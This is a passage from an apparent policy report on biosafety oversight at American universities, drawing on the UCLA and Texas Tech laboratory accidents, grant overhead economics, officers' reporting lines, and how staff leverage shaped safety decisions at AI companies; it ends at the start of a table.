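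Because the scale depended on how serious an incident was, it dealt poorly with the kind of PI Basbug's coordinators complained about, who ignores the same small problems for years but may never cause an incident bad enough for the heavier penalties. The discretion was reasonable for ordinary lapses, which even careful laboratories have, but Eastern's attorney worried that the exceptions would "gobble up the rule". It also left staff to decide when repeated lapses had become defiance, and then to persuade someone senior to agree.

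When the attorney edited the committee's finished draft of the list, mostly correcting its grammar, the members were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long time. They said the edits erased nuances they had agreed on, and asked for full minutes and recorded votes before they would continue.

The university's safety staff went from office to office registering each laboratory, and every PI had to sign a statement that they had read the list of their responsibilities. Surveys still showed that familiarity with the system varied widely, and an audit found that many professors didn't know it well.

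### The fire at UCLA

The best-known case of an inspection without follow-up ended in a death at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Patrick Harran, an organic chemist, joined the university in July 2008 with tenure, a named chair and $3.2 million to set up his laboratory. Three months later he hired Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old with a recent bachelor's degree in chemistry, as a research assistant.

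On 30 October a safety officer, Michael Wheatley, inspected Harran's temporary laboratories. He found too much flammable solvent outside the proper cabinets. He also found people without lab coats, and told a graduate student that everyone had to wear one. Wheatley had started inspecting laboratories only that month, and the department had about 250 of them.

PIs generally had 30 days to correct such problems. *Learning From UCLA* (Kemsley, 2009) traces the follow-up through emails. On 5 November Wheatley asked Harran to arrange a time to go over the report. Harran replied a week later that his temporary rooms were overcrowded and disorganised, and asked to wait until his group moved into its permanent ones. Wheatley answered, "That should be no problem," and the group did not move until early January.

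On 29 December Sangji was using a plastic syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. The plunger came out of the syringe and the liquid set her clothes alight. She was wearing a synthetic sweatshirt and no lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, investigated. Baudendistel (2009) concluded in *Investigation Report* that Harran had failed to make sure Sangji was properly trained, and that the university had neglected its legal duties. Staff in UCLA's safety office knew that researchers in virtually all its laboratories routinely went without lab coats, and regarded this as part of the culture. Two other researchers without coats had been burned in the previous 14 months, one of them a week before Sangji.

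Senior safety staff disagreed about what power they had. William Peck, who managed laboratory inspections, told Baudendistel that his office had no authority to make PIs fix problems. If a PI did nothing, the inspector wrote another report, and Peck could ask the director for help with serious cases. The director, James Gibson, said inspectors could shut a laboratory if they saw "something serious", but he couldn't recall one ever doing so. Peck also said it was hard to convince the professors about lab coats, and that if the professors didn't enforce the rule, nobody did.

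Harran gave a different account, saying the inspector had never made clear who was breaking which rule, and that Wheatley had told the graduate student that coats weren't compulsory. He also said he encouraged people to wear coats and had always seen Sangji in one. Others in the laboratory told investigators that most of them didn't routinely wear coats and that Harran knew. He can't have missed this by being away, because his office was one floor above and he usually visited the laboratories three or four times a day.

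The delay is better evidence that professors in general could put off UCLA's safety staff than that stars got special treatment. Harran had a plausible reason for asking, and researchers all over the university were ignoring the same rule. Wheatley was a new inspector and may well have found it hard to refuse the holder of a named chair, but there is no evidence that a less prominent chemist would have got a different answer.

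A follow-up visit might not have saved Sangji. Baudendistel judged that an ordinary cotton coat would have been wholly inadequate against tert-butyllithium, which required fire-resistant clothing, so a visit that only got everyone into cotton coats would have left her poorly protected. Wheatley's inspections also didn't cover whether people had the right training for particular chemicals.

The legal case lasted almost a decade. Cal/OSHA fined the university $31,875 in 2009, partly for failing to correct the problems Wheatley had found. In December 2011 prosecutors charged Harran with four felony counts of wilfully violating safety standards, and the university with three. This was thought to be the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Harran faced up to four and a half years in jail, as reported in the Center for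 Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012).

Prosecutors dropped the charges against the university in July 2012, after its governing board agreed to safety measures and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. In June 2014 Harran made a deal that let him avoid trial if he met certain conditions for five years. He agreed to do 800 hours of community service, teach chemistry to inner-city students in the summers and pay $10,000 to a burn centre. He didn't have to plead guilty, but he and the university agreed not to deny responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, according to UCLA. In September 2018 a judge dismissed the case nine months early, over the prosecutors' objections. Sangji's family, who had called the deal little more than a slap on the wrist, learned of the dismissal five days later.

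Harran was still a professor at UCLA. In 2015, colleagues elsewhere nominated him as a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, an honour for scientific achievement. The association dropped the nomination after Sangji's family objected.

UCLA changed its inspections within months of the fire. In *Laboratory safety on campus*, Chancellor Block announced that laboratories would have to correct critical violations and be reinspected within 48 hours instead of the usual 30 days. UCLA also set up a formal process for quickly telling deans when a laboratory had not corrected a critical violation, which gave inspectors an option besides writing another report.

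## Why institutions depend on their star researchers

Leverage is the power a person has over an institution because of what it would lose if they left or objected. Leverage may help explain why better-funded laboratories had more safety violations.

Leverage and status often go together, but a person can have much of one and little of the other. A Nobel laureate who no longer holds grants has high status, yet the university would lose little income if she left. A technician who alone knows how to keep an expensive microscope running has little status but a good deal of leverage, at least until someone else learns the job. Leverage also depends on having somewhere else to go, because an institution needn't fear losing someone nobody else would hire.

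### Outside money and power inside a university

In two papers published in 1974, Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer studied how money and power were related at the University of Illinois. They asked the heads of 29 departments to rate each department's power, including their own, on an eight-point scale. They defined power as a department's ability to move the university's decisions closer to what it wanted. They also counted each department's seats on important committees, and the two measures largely matched. They compared the departments' power with 13 years of budgets.

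Powerful departments got a larger share of the general budget, which administrators could distribute fairly freely. This held even after the researchers adjusted for teaching load, national rank and number of faculty. Teaching load also mattered, but the more powerful a department was, the less its budget depended on how much it taught.

The researchers also found that outside grants and contracts matched departments' power ratings more closely than graduate students, national prestige or undergraduates did. Department heads ranked outside money fourth among seven things a department could contribute, behind those three. The share of a department's faculty paid from restricted funds, which outsiders give for particular purposes, had a correlation of 0.76 with its rated power, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.62 for the number of graduate students and 0.14 for undergraduate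 teaching.

These are correlations among 29 departments, and the influence could run the other way, since a powerful department can get the space and fellowships that help it win grants. Pfeffer and another colleague found in 1980 that grants also correlated with power at two University of California campuses, and that power affected budgets more at the campus where money was scarcer. Ellen Chaffee repeated the Illinois analysis at Stanford and found that power mattered there too, though less. All of these studies are about departments and budgets, so they support only the general point that a university gives more say to those who bring in money, and don't show that it lets them break safety rules.

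Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, later defended this kind of power as a way of keeping an organisation in touch with its actual circumstances. The argument makes some sense when a university is deciding which laboratories to build, because people who win grants probably know what funders want. But a PI's success with funders is no evidence about risk, so the argument is much weaker when a committee is deciding whether an experiment is safe.

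### What a large grant brings in

A federal research grant pays for a project's direct costs, such as salaries and chemicals, and for overhead, also called indirect costs, which is the share paid to the institution for buildings and administration. *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a brief from the American think tank IFP, explains how the government sets the amount of overhead.

The university adds up what it has spent on shared facilities and administration. After an audit of the figures, it negotiates a percentage rate with the federal government. When one of its scientists wins a grant, the university applies the rate to the direct costs after subtracting exclusions, mainly major equipment and most of the money passed on to partner institutions. In IFP's example, a grant has direct costs of $1 million, of which $275,000 is excluded. A 60% rate on the remaining $725,000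 gives the university $435,000, or 43.5% of the full direct costs. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) found a similar gap at more than 350 institutions, where negotiated rates averaged 58% but NIH paid an average of 42%.

Suppose a PI has $3 million a year in eligible direct costs at a university with a 55% overhead rate. The grants also bring in $1.65 million a year in overhead, for a total of $4.65 million. If the university has three biosafety officers who each cost $130,000 a year in pay and benefits, this one PI's overhead would cover their combined $390,000 more than four times over. At a 15% rate, the overhead would be $450,000, which would still cover the officers but leave only $60,000 for the building, the electricity, the accountants and everything else.

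Overhead may pay part of the officers' own salaries, because it helps fund the staff who check that research meets safety standards. But since 1991, universities have been unable to recover administrative costs above a ceiling of 26%, and IFP counts compliance with biosecurity rules among those costs. If a university is already at the ceiling and treats biosafety as administration, hiring another officer brings in no extra overhead, whereas hiring another successful PI does.

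### Whether overhead is really a gain

A PI is less lucrative than a comparison of overhead with a payroll suggests, because overhead reimburses real costs. The government adopted this principle of "no profit, no loss" during the Second World War. Universities may lose money on research, in which case a university that lost a star might save more money than it gave up. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates & Recovery* (2026), which two associations of research universities commissioned, concludes that universities probably recover less of their actual overhead than private companies do.

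Some costs would end when the PI left, such as the power her freezers use and the disposal of her chemical waste. But the university would still have to maintain the building, repay any loan that financed it and pay the staff who served many laboratories. If $1 million of the $1.65 million covered continuing costs like these, the university would have to find that much elsewhere every year until another funded PI took over the space. The university might recover part of the shortfall when it next negotiated its rate, because spreading the same building costs over less research produces a higher rate.

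The university would also lose the $3 million in direct costs, which pays students, technicians and perhaps part of the PI's own salary. Replacing her would be expensive too. UCLA, for example, committed $3.2 million to setting up Patrick Harran's laboratory. A star therefore has leverage even if she isn't profitable, as long as losing her would leave the university with bills it couldn't quickly get rid of.

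### How few people bring in the money

Most PIs receive far less than $3 million a year. Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021), in *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding*, analysed NIH's records for 34,936 PIs in the 2020 fiscal year. The median, including overhead, was $4.8 million for the top 1% (349 people) and $0.4 million for everyone else. The PI in the example, with $4.65 million, would be close to the middle of the top 1%. At a 55% rate, an ordinary PI's $0.4 million would include at most about $142,000 in overhead, so the university would need about 12 such PIs to replace the star's overhead.

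The top 1% of principal investigators (PIs) received nearly 10% of NIH funding in recent years, up from 8% in 1998. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* (2018) puts the share of the top 10% at 40%. But most PIs hold a single grant, and only about one in five applications for a new one succeeds, according to *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators*. A PI with one grant probably needs the university's help more than the university needs them.

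An NIH working group reported in 2019 that this concentration "incentivizes universities to protect researchers bringing in high levels of grant funding", as Lauer and Roychowdhury note. The group was studying sexual harassment and relaying what people had repeatedly told it, so its report is weak evidence about biosafety. Still, a dean tempted to overlook a star's harassment would presumably also be tempted to overlook a star's safety violation. In 2017 NIH considered limiting each PI to roughly the equivalent of three standard research grants, which would have spread the leverage among more people. Some scientists strongly disliked the plan, and NIH dropped it.

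Institutions also differ in how much they depend on any one researcher. The top tenth of organisations receive about 70% of NIH's research project money, and a university with hundreds of funded PIs can absorb the loss of one, but a smaller university with a single star can't. Even at a rich university, one department may depend heavily on two or three people, and its head is often the first person a safety officer asks for support.

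### The attempt to cap overhead at 15%

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would cap overhead payments at 15% for every institution. According to CROWE (2025), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, NIH said that $9 billion of the $35 billion it had granted the year before had gone to overhead, and that the cap would save more than $4 billion a year. IFP estimated that most institutions would lose 15–20% of their NIH funding.

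The cap never took effect. Opponents sued within days, and a federal court blocked it permanently that April. An appeals court upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026) reports. The judges found that the cap violated NIH's own regulations and a restriction Congress had attached to NIH's funding. The Trump administration then let the deadline to appeal to the Supreme Court pass, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026).

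The dispute has moved to Congress and the White House. The president's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year still included the 15% cap. A rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 would leave negotiated rates alone but direct agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates when all else is equal, according to *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026). Senate spending bills released in November would keep the rates negotiated for 2024, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Negotiations were still going on later that month. The government's temporary funding and a temporary block on the proposed rule both expire on 11 December, according to Research!America's *Finalize FY27 Appropriations and Block the OMB Proposed Rule*.

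A 15% rate would cut the example PI's overhead by $1.2 million a year, but it might not reduce her leverage much. She would still bring in $3 million in direct costs, and a university short of money might be even more anxious to keep her. But if her work needed a costly building that her grants no longer paid for, the university might be more willing to let her go. The university might also employ fewer safety staff to save money.

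### The threat to leave

A PI's leverage is easiest to see when another university offers them a job. The PI can take the offer to the dean, who may respond with a retention package that includes a higher salary, more space, new equipment or a job for a spouse. The dean and the PI may never mention safety, but the dean now knows that the PI could leave and what it would cost to keep them.

NIH awards grants to institutions, not to individual scientists, so a principal investigator who changes universities can take a grant along only if the old university gives it up and NIH approves the move. Universities generally agree, because a grant is of little use without the scientist who planned the work. Students, technicians and equipment often move too.

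A university can lose staff and a lot of funding when a single scientist leaves. In 2015 Paul Aisen, who ran a national programme of Alzheimer's research at the University of California, San Diego, left for the University of Southern California. Members of his staff went with him, and much of the programme's funding followed. The University of California sued, in a dispute unrelated to laboratory safety. In 2019 the University of Southern California apologised and paid $50 million to settle.

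A PI's threat to leave is less convincing when the complaint is about biosafety, because almost any American university that could house a large biomedical laboratory takes NIH money and must follow the same Guidelines. The PI would need approval from the new university's IBC and would lose months moving. The new committee might be more lenient, but the PI couldn't count on it. A dean who backs the biosafety officer therefore runs less risk than the size of the grants suggests, unless the PI was already thinking of leaving for other reasons.

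### Competition for AI researchers

AI companies don't rely on their researchers for grants, but when one leaves, the company loses knowledge, time and perhaps the colleagues who follow, and a competitor may benefit from all three. Training the largest models costs so much that even small improvements can be very valuable. If a researcher made $10 billion worth of computing 1% more productive, the improvement would be worth $100 million to the company.

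In June 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was competing with Meta for the same people, and it is doubtful that such offers were typical. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office that month, publicly denied that they had received such bonuses.

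The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted about $250 million after meeting its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The second offer was roughly $62 million a year, about 38 times the overhead in the university example. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch refused at first but joined the company in October 2025.

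Other companies paid more to keep their staff. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's stock-based pay for 2025 at an average of about $1.5 million per employee. The moves continued in 2026. In January, two other founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. By February, half of the 12 founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left.

Researchers at AI companies can also move more quickly than those at universities, because they have no laboratory to rebuild and because California, where many of these companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. But a company that pays in shares released over several years gains some power over its researchers, who could lose a fortune by leaving early or being dismissed.

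These reports show that executives would have a strong reason to avoid annoying a researcher with outside offers over a delay for a safety test, though none describes a researcher using an offer to escape one. Unlike a PI under the NIH Guidelines, the researcher might find looser rules at a rival company.

### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled a nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no formal power to reverse its decision. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

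Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced three days later that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. OpenAI's staff then sent the board a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director.

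The board agreed late on 21 November to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed. The directors had still had the formal authority to refuse, but refusing might have left them in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

The employees had several possible motives. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them little explanation. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their threat was believable largely because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Investors were also applying pressure, so it is hard to say how much the letter achieved by itself.

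The revolt is strong evidence that staff can defeat a board, but much weaker evidence that they would defeat a safety decision. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. A board that had published clear test results and explained why it was stopping a model might have kept more staff on its side.

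### Whether safety researchers have the same leverage

Some safety researchers are hard to replace, and rival companies want them. Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, a competitor, within two weeks. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues had earlier left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic.

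But when a safety researcher leaves, the company also loses someone who might have objected to its plans. Leaders who think the safety team is too cautious may be relieved when its members leave. They are unlikely to feel that way about the person who makes training runs work. A safety researcher's leverage therefore depends on whether leaders value the safety work, or at least fear that a departure would bring bad publicity, cause trouble with regulators or affect other staff.

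The departures of 2024 had mixed results. Sutskever, the superalignment team's other leader, left at about the same time as Leike. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. The company responded to the resignations by dissolving the team and moving its remaining members into other groups. Later that month it created the Safety and Security Committee. Given the timing, the criticism may have played a part, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and had other reasons to show that it had oversight.

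Departing staff changed OpenAI's exit contracts. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised in writing never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their promises. Former staff could then speak out more easily, but the remaining safety staff gained no more power over models. The case doesn't show whether staff can change decisions about a model by resigning over it.

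Safety staff might have more leverage if a company couldn't release a model without them. Similarly, a university doing level 3 recombinant work would have to replace its only biosafety officer quickly. A safety team could threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but it is a much smaller part of the company. Executives might give its tests to somebody else, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its Preparedness team.

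## To whom the biosafety officer reports

A star researcher who dislikes a biosafety officer's decision may complain to the officer's boss. The outcome depends on the officer's reporting line, the chain of superiors who appoint, pay, assess and can overrule the officer. Reporting lines vary among American universities. Those that keep officers furthest from the pursuit of grants also tend to give them the least influence over professors.

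### Four tests of independence

A biosafety officer is independent to the extent that the people whose work the officer judges, and the people who would lose most from a refusal, have no hold over the officer. Four questions test this:

- Who appoints the officer, and who can dismiss them?
- Who sets the officer's pay and the budget for the work?
- Who can overrule the officer's decisions?
- Whom can the officer reach directly, without going through a superior?

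The person who appoints a biosafety officer may not control the officer's budget. An officer appointed by the university president may still have to ask the biology department for money to hire an inspector.

Independence is different from neutrality, which means judging each case on its merits. An officer may be fair despite being paid by the research office, and reporting only to the president doesn't rule out a prejudice against virologists. Independence is also different from competence, since a better-qualified officer would be just as easy to overrule. In a letter to NIH, ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety, asked for a clear definition of the officer's role and for clear authority and funding for biosafety oversight. But it strongly opposed making advanced degrees or credentials compulsory, partly because simpler programmes may not need them.

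The laboratory safety office at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs its own laboratories, did badly on several of these tests. In 2014 the agency discovered boxes of smallpox virus that it had stored improperly, and in 2017 it created an office to oversee safety in all its laboratories. Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Laboratory Safety* (2020) that the office's director ranked below the directors of the scientific centres it was meant to oversee. The office had to negotiate with those centres every year for much of its money, which let them influence its priorities. It also couldn't inspect their laboratories unannounced, and some laboratories refused to let its staff in, as Government Executive (2020) reported. Two members of Congress had already complained in 2016 that the agency's laboratory safety director reported to the commissioner through the chief scientist's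 office, according to RAPS's *Congressmen Question FDA Over Office of Laboratory Safety*.

The FDA has since dealt with the problem of access. Its rules now provide for unannounced inspections, and the office inspected laboratories 41 times between 2022 and August 2025. The office's funding has been harder to fix. In May 2024 the FDA reported that the office had $5.6 million directly from Congress and approval for another $1.79 million, about a quarter of the total, from a fund that the centres and another division under its oversight pay into. In December 2025 the agency was still trying to replace that share with direct funding. Direct funding can also be cut, and the White House had halved its request for the office in fiscal 2020, to $2.5 million. The health department's inspector general plans to assess whether the office has enough authority and independence (*FDA Oversight of Laboratory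 Safety*).

### Under the vice president for research

A vice president for research is responsible for expanding research and will usually look successful if the university wins more grants and recruits more prominent scientists. At Tennessee Tech (2026), the IBC reports to a vice president whose title covers both research and economic development. At Virginia Tech (2018), the vice president for research and innovation is the institutional official who supports the committee.

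An officer in the research office can learn about a risky project before the PI has hired anyone or ordered equipment, because grant applications usually pass through that office. The vice president controls internal research money and research policy, so a professor who ignores the officer's emails will probably answer one from the vice president.

But the vice president may have recruited the scientist the officer wants to restrain. In an anonymous comment that ABSA International attached to its letter, one biosafety officer complained about leaving compliance to whoever is "handing over the giant grant checks and recruiting the rock star PIs". The officer wrote that such a person has an incentive to make sure everything is always in compliance. The officer had worked at a university for ten years and hinted at personal experience, but described no specific case.

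A vice president in this position would seldom need to overturn a decision openly. They might only have to ask the officer to reconsider, delay hiring a second inspector, or remark at the annual review that researchers find the officer difficult. These actions would leave little record, which may be one reason documented examples are scarce.

### Under finance and administration

Some universities put their EHS office in the division that manages money and buildings. The vice president who runs that division has to balance the budget, keep the buildings working and avoid lawsuits.

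The University of North Texas' *Biosafety*, a policy that took effect in 2005, put the vice president for finance and administration in charge of the whole system. The vice president appointed the biosafety officer, the IBC's chair and all its members. The officer reported significant problems and violations to both the IBC and the vice president. The officer had a vote on the IBC and could become its chair, although the chair voted only to break a tie. Only the IBC could suspend a PI's approval.

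On the first of the four tests, this officer was well separated from the research office, which had no part in the appointment. The policy did not mention pay or the safety budget. It gave no administrator the right to reverse a suspension, but the vice president appointed every committee member for a three-year term and so could influence the committee in other ways. The officer could reach regulators directly, because dealing with them was part of the job. The main weakness was that one official appointed everyone involved, so the officer had no other superior to turn to if that official lost interest in biosafety.

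A finance vice president has less reason than a research vice president to care about a particular experiment, and can more easily find money to fix a broken fume hood. But the finance office knows how much overhead a star's grants bring in, so the star still has some leverage there. Professors also answer to a department chair, a dean and the provost (the university's chief academic officer), not to the finance office. An environmental health and safety (EHS) office under finance can therefore write to a professor repeatedly without reaching anyone who can make the professor comply.

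### The explosion at Texas Tech

That was the situation at Texas Tech University on 7 January 2010, when a chemical detonated in a graduate student's hands. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. His laboratory was studying explosive compounds for an explosives-detection programme funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The two PIs had told some students to make no more than 100 milligrams at a time, but had never written the limit down. The injured student and a first-year colleague wanted enough material for all their tests, so they made about 10 grams without consulting either PI.

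In *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, examined the university's safety oversight as well as the students' mistake. It found that a departmental safety adviser and an EHS inspector both checked the 118 chemistry laboratories. They frequently reported violations to the PI and the department chair, but often nobody fixed the problem. The EHS office had no power to close a laboratory and saw itself as a consultant. It was part of the facilities office, under the vice president for administration and finance. Nobody required or expected it to send its findings to the provost or the vice president for research.

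The reports therefore went no higher than the chair. A chair at Texas Tech also ran a laboratory and had to enforce safety among fellow professors. The investigators concluded that someone above the chair needed authority over safety.

They also found that professors treated their laboratories as "fiefdoms" and did much as they pleased, though each nominally had a superior. Some PIs thought that inspectors who told the chair about a violation were "building a case" against them. Some felt that inspections got in the way of research, or said they couldn't "babysit" their students. In its summary of the findings, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2011) said that each PI decided how far safety policies applied in their own laboratory.

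The board advised universities to have laboratory inspectors report directly to a person or office with the authority to make improvements. Texas Tech had already changed its EHS director's reporting line from finance to the vice president for research, and *TTU's Ongoing Response* says it also hired more inspectors. According to *TTU Self-Imposed Recommendations*, the university's president wanted laboratory safety to count in the annual evaluations of professors, departments and colleges, and wanted the university to report its progress to the board every year. These measures could matter as much as the new reporting line, because an evaluation gives a professor a personal reason to fix a violation, and a yearly report to a federal agency makes it harder for a vice president to drop the subject.

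The investigation is good evidence that inspectors' findings are not acted on if the inspectors can't reach anyone with power over professors. It is much weaker evidence that the new reporting line made the laboratories safer. The university's list of responses includes reports on two further incidents in October 2011, although a university that has started to take reporting seriously will also record more incidents. A better reporting line might not have prevented the explosion either, because the students decided on their own to make a larger batch, and an inspector was unlikely to be in the room at the time.

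A biosafety officer would also have had more support than these inspectors. The research agreements required a committee to approve any work with recombinant DNA before it began, but didn't require this for work with explosives.

The board's advice doesn't settle where a biosafety officer should work, either. The board asked for a superior with authority over researchers. The vice president for research has plenty, but also has the strongest reason to keep star researchers happy. The provost would also satisfy the board's advice and has direct authority over the faculty, but is responsible for the university's academic standing and may be just as reluctant to lose a star. A university that chooses the research office could reduce the risk by requiring the president's consent to dismiss the officer or cut the safety budget.

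### Compliance offices and direct access to the top

Some universities manage biosafety together with other research compliance. At Boston University, one associate vice president oversaw EHS, animal facilities, research integrity, export controls, privacy and a board that reviews research on people, according to NCABR (2018), a biomedical research association. The head of such an office succeeds by passing audits and avoiding penalties. Staff who share information can spot a PI who is late with both animal approvals and biosafety paperwork, and biosafety may gain some of the standing of the better-established committees. Several people who commented through ABSA International wanted this.

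A compliance office can also come to focus more on records than on hazards. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026), a white paper based on surveys, workshops and discussions with practitioners, argues that unclear and changing rules push institutions towards decisions they can defend to a reviewer, which may not be the decisions that best reduce risk. If the compliance office is part of the research office, a star researcher can still complain to the same vice president, who is only one level further above the biosafety officer.

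An officer could instead report to the president or the board, or at least have the right to go to them. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers*, a 2008 proposal for running laboratories at biosafety level 4, describes the biosafety officer as an independent adviser to the head of the institution. The director of such a laboratory is often both its lead scientist and the person senior leaders rely on to keep it safe, so without a separate adviser, those leaders might hear about safety only from someone whose own experiments are at stake.

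Direct access to the president helps most in a serious dispute. A president can overrule a dean or a vice president, and has to think about lawsuits and the university's reputation as well as its grants. But presidents are busy, and may stop meeting with an officer who brings them minor disputes, such as one about waste bins. An officer who can only advise has no power if the president decides to keep the star researcher happy. A board is further removed from any one scientist, but it usually meets only a few times a year and depends on the president for much of its information.

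Officers may also have a line of communication outside the institution. Under Canada's proposed licensing system for work with pathogens, each institution's biological safety officer was to deal with the national public health agency and have access to all the records the job required, according to *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective*.

### How universities place and staff biosafety

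The biosafety officer and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) often have different superiors. In a survey of American institutions, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* (Johnson and Dobos, 2019) found that IBCs most commonly belonged to the same administrative unit as the committees that review animal and human research, but that at most institutions the biosafety officer reported to a different unit.

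The University of Pittsburgh's *Responsibility, Authority, and Resources for Biosafety* (2008) describes one such split, in which the biosafety officer works in the EHS department and the research compliance office provides administrative support for the IBC. The officer sits on the IBC, and approves containment facilities and the operating procedures for level 3 research. A separate biohazards committee mediates disputes about how to handle or contain dangerous material. Splitting the work between two offices gives the officer two routes for a complaint, so one unsympathetic superior is less likely to suppress it. But staff in each office can also assume that the other office is dealing with a difficult PI.

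Johnson and Dobos found that only 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the IBC, compared with 86% for the animal research committee and 85% for the human subjects committee. The biosafety programme itself had at least one full-time employee at 83% of institutions.

*Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* (Tran, 2025) combines five voluntary surveys of people responsible for biosafety in the United States, with 2,437 responses. Over half the respondents worked at universities, and most of the others worked in government or industry. The share who worked alone fell from 30% in 2013 (356 responses) to 18% in 2024 (520 responses). The share of institutions with a lone officer is probably higher than the share of respondents who work alone, because a larger team can submit several responses.

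Teams grew, but more of their members did biosafety part-time. The share of respondents who spent a quarter or less of their working time on it rose from 24.5% in 2013 to 39% in 2023, when 409 people responded. Someone in that position presumably has other duties, and perhaps another boss who cares more about those. Even an officer who is independent in their biosafety work may worry about what a professor will say to that boss.

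Staffing may affect whether violations are reported. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 541 biosafety professionals and found that institutions with larger teams tended to have more effective ways of reporting non-compliance. Larger teams might make reporting easier, or institutions that take violations seriously might hire more people.

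### Whether independence costs the officer information

Gillum and Vogel make the fullest recent case for changing how institutions organise biosafety. They argue that biosafety staff have the expertise but often lack the authority and organisational position to act on it. Reporting lines determine whether staff can reach leadership and get resources, and calls for a better "safety culture" achieve little if the lines stay the same. Officers may soften, delay or withhold a warning because speaking plainly could damage their relationships or make them look obstructive. Their white paper recommends involving officers earlier, giving them the power to halt work when nobody can manage the risk responsibly, and protecting them from competing pressures within the institution.

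The white paper reports practitioners' opinions and does not compare institutions with different reporting lines. Biosafety professionals also have an interest in concluding that they need more authority. The recent sources overlap, because Tran, who analysed the staffing surveys, and Joshua Turse, ABSA International's secretary, both took part in the project. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

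The main argument against an independent office is that its officers may learn less about what happens at the bench. Officers depend on what researchers choose to tell them, and researchers may say less to an officer whose distant superior can punish them. The officer would then have to rely on forms and scheduled inspections, much as Eastern's biosafety officers did.

Gillum and Vogel's white paper partly supports this argument. They say that federal officials and outside reviewers work from standardised reports that miss workarounds in the laboratory. Much of the risk arises between formal reviews, when people repeat or enlarge an experiment or new staff take over. Texas Tech's students enlarged an experiment this way when they went from milligrams to grams. Gillum and Vogel also note that some officers without formal authority influence decisions because researchers trust them, though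 this influence is uneven and hard to sustain. They say that researchers sometimes withhold information or delay talking to biosafety staff, but attribute this mainly to fear of public scrutiny, lost funding and political attention rather than to where the officer works.

The argument is stronger against officers who rarely visit the laboratory than against officers with an independent boss. Eastern's radiation staff had good relations with researchers largely because they visited often, and an officer who reports to the president can still visit a laboratory every week. Having little authority doesn't guarantee goodwill, either. Texas Tech's inspectors could not close a laboratory and reported to an office with no authority over the faculty, but some professors still thought the inspectors were building a case against them.

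## Review committees that defer or stop working

Even when a biosafety officer is well placed, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) usually decides whether to approve a riskier experiment. Some IBCs have gone years without meeting, and others have approved proposals with little scrutiny. But a committee that has never refused a proposal may still be working well, because its members may get researchers to fix problems before the vote.

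### Why a committee might never refuse

Four conditions can leave a star researcher's proposal unopposed. In the table, a quorum is the minimum number of members who must attend for a vote to count.

| Condition | What the members do | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|---|
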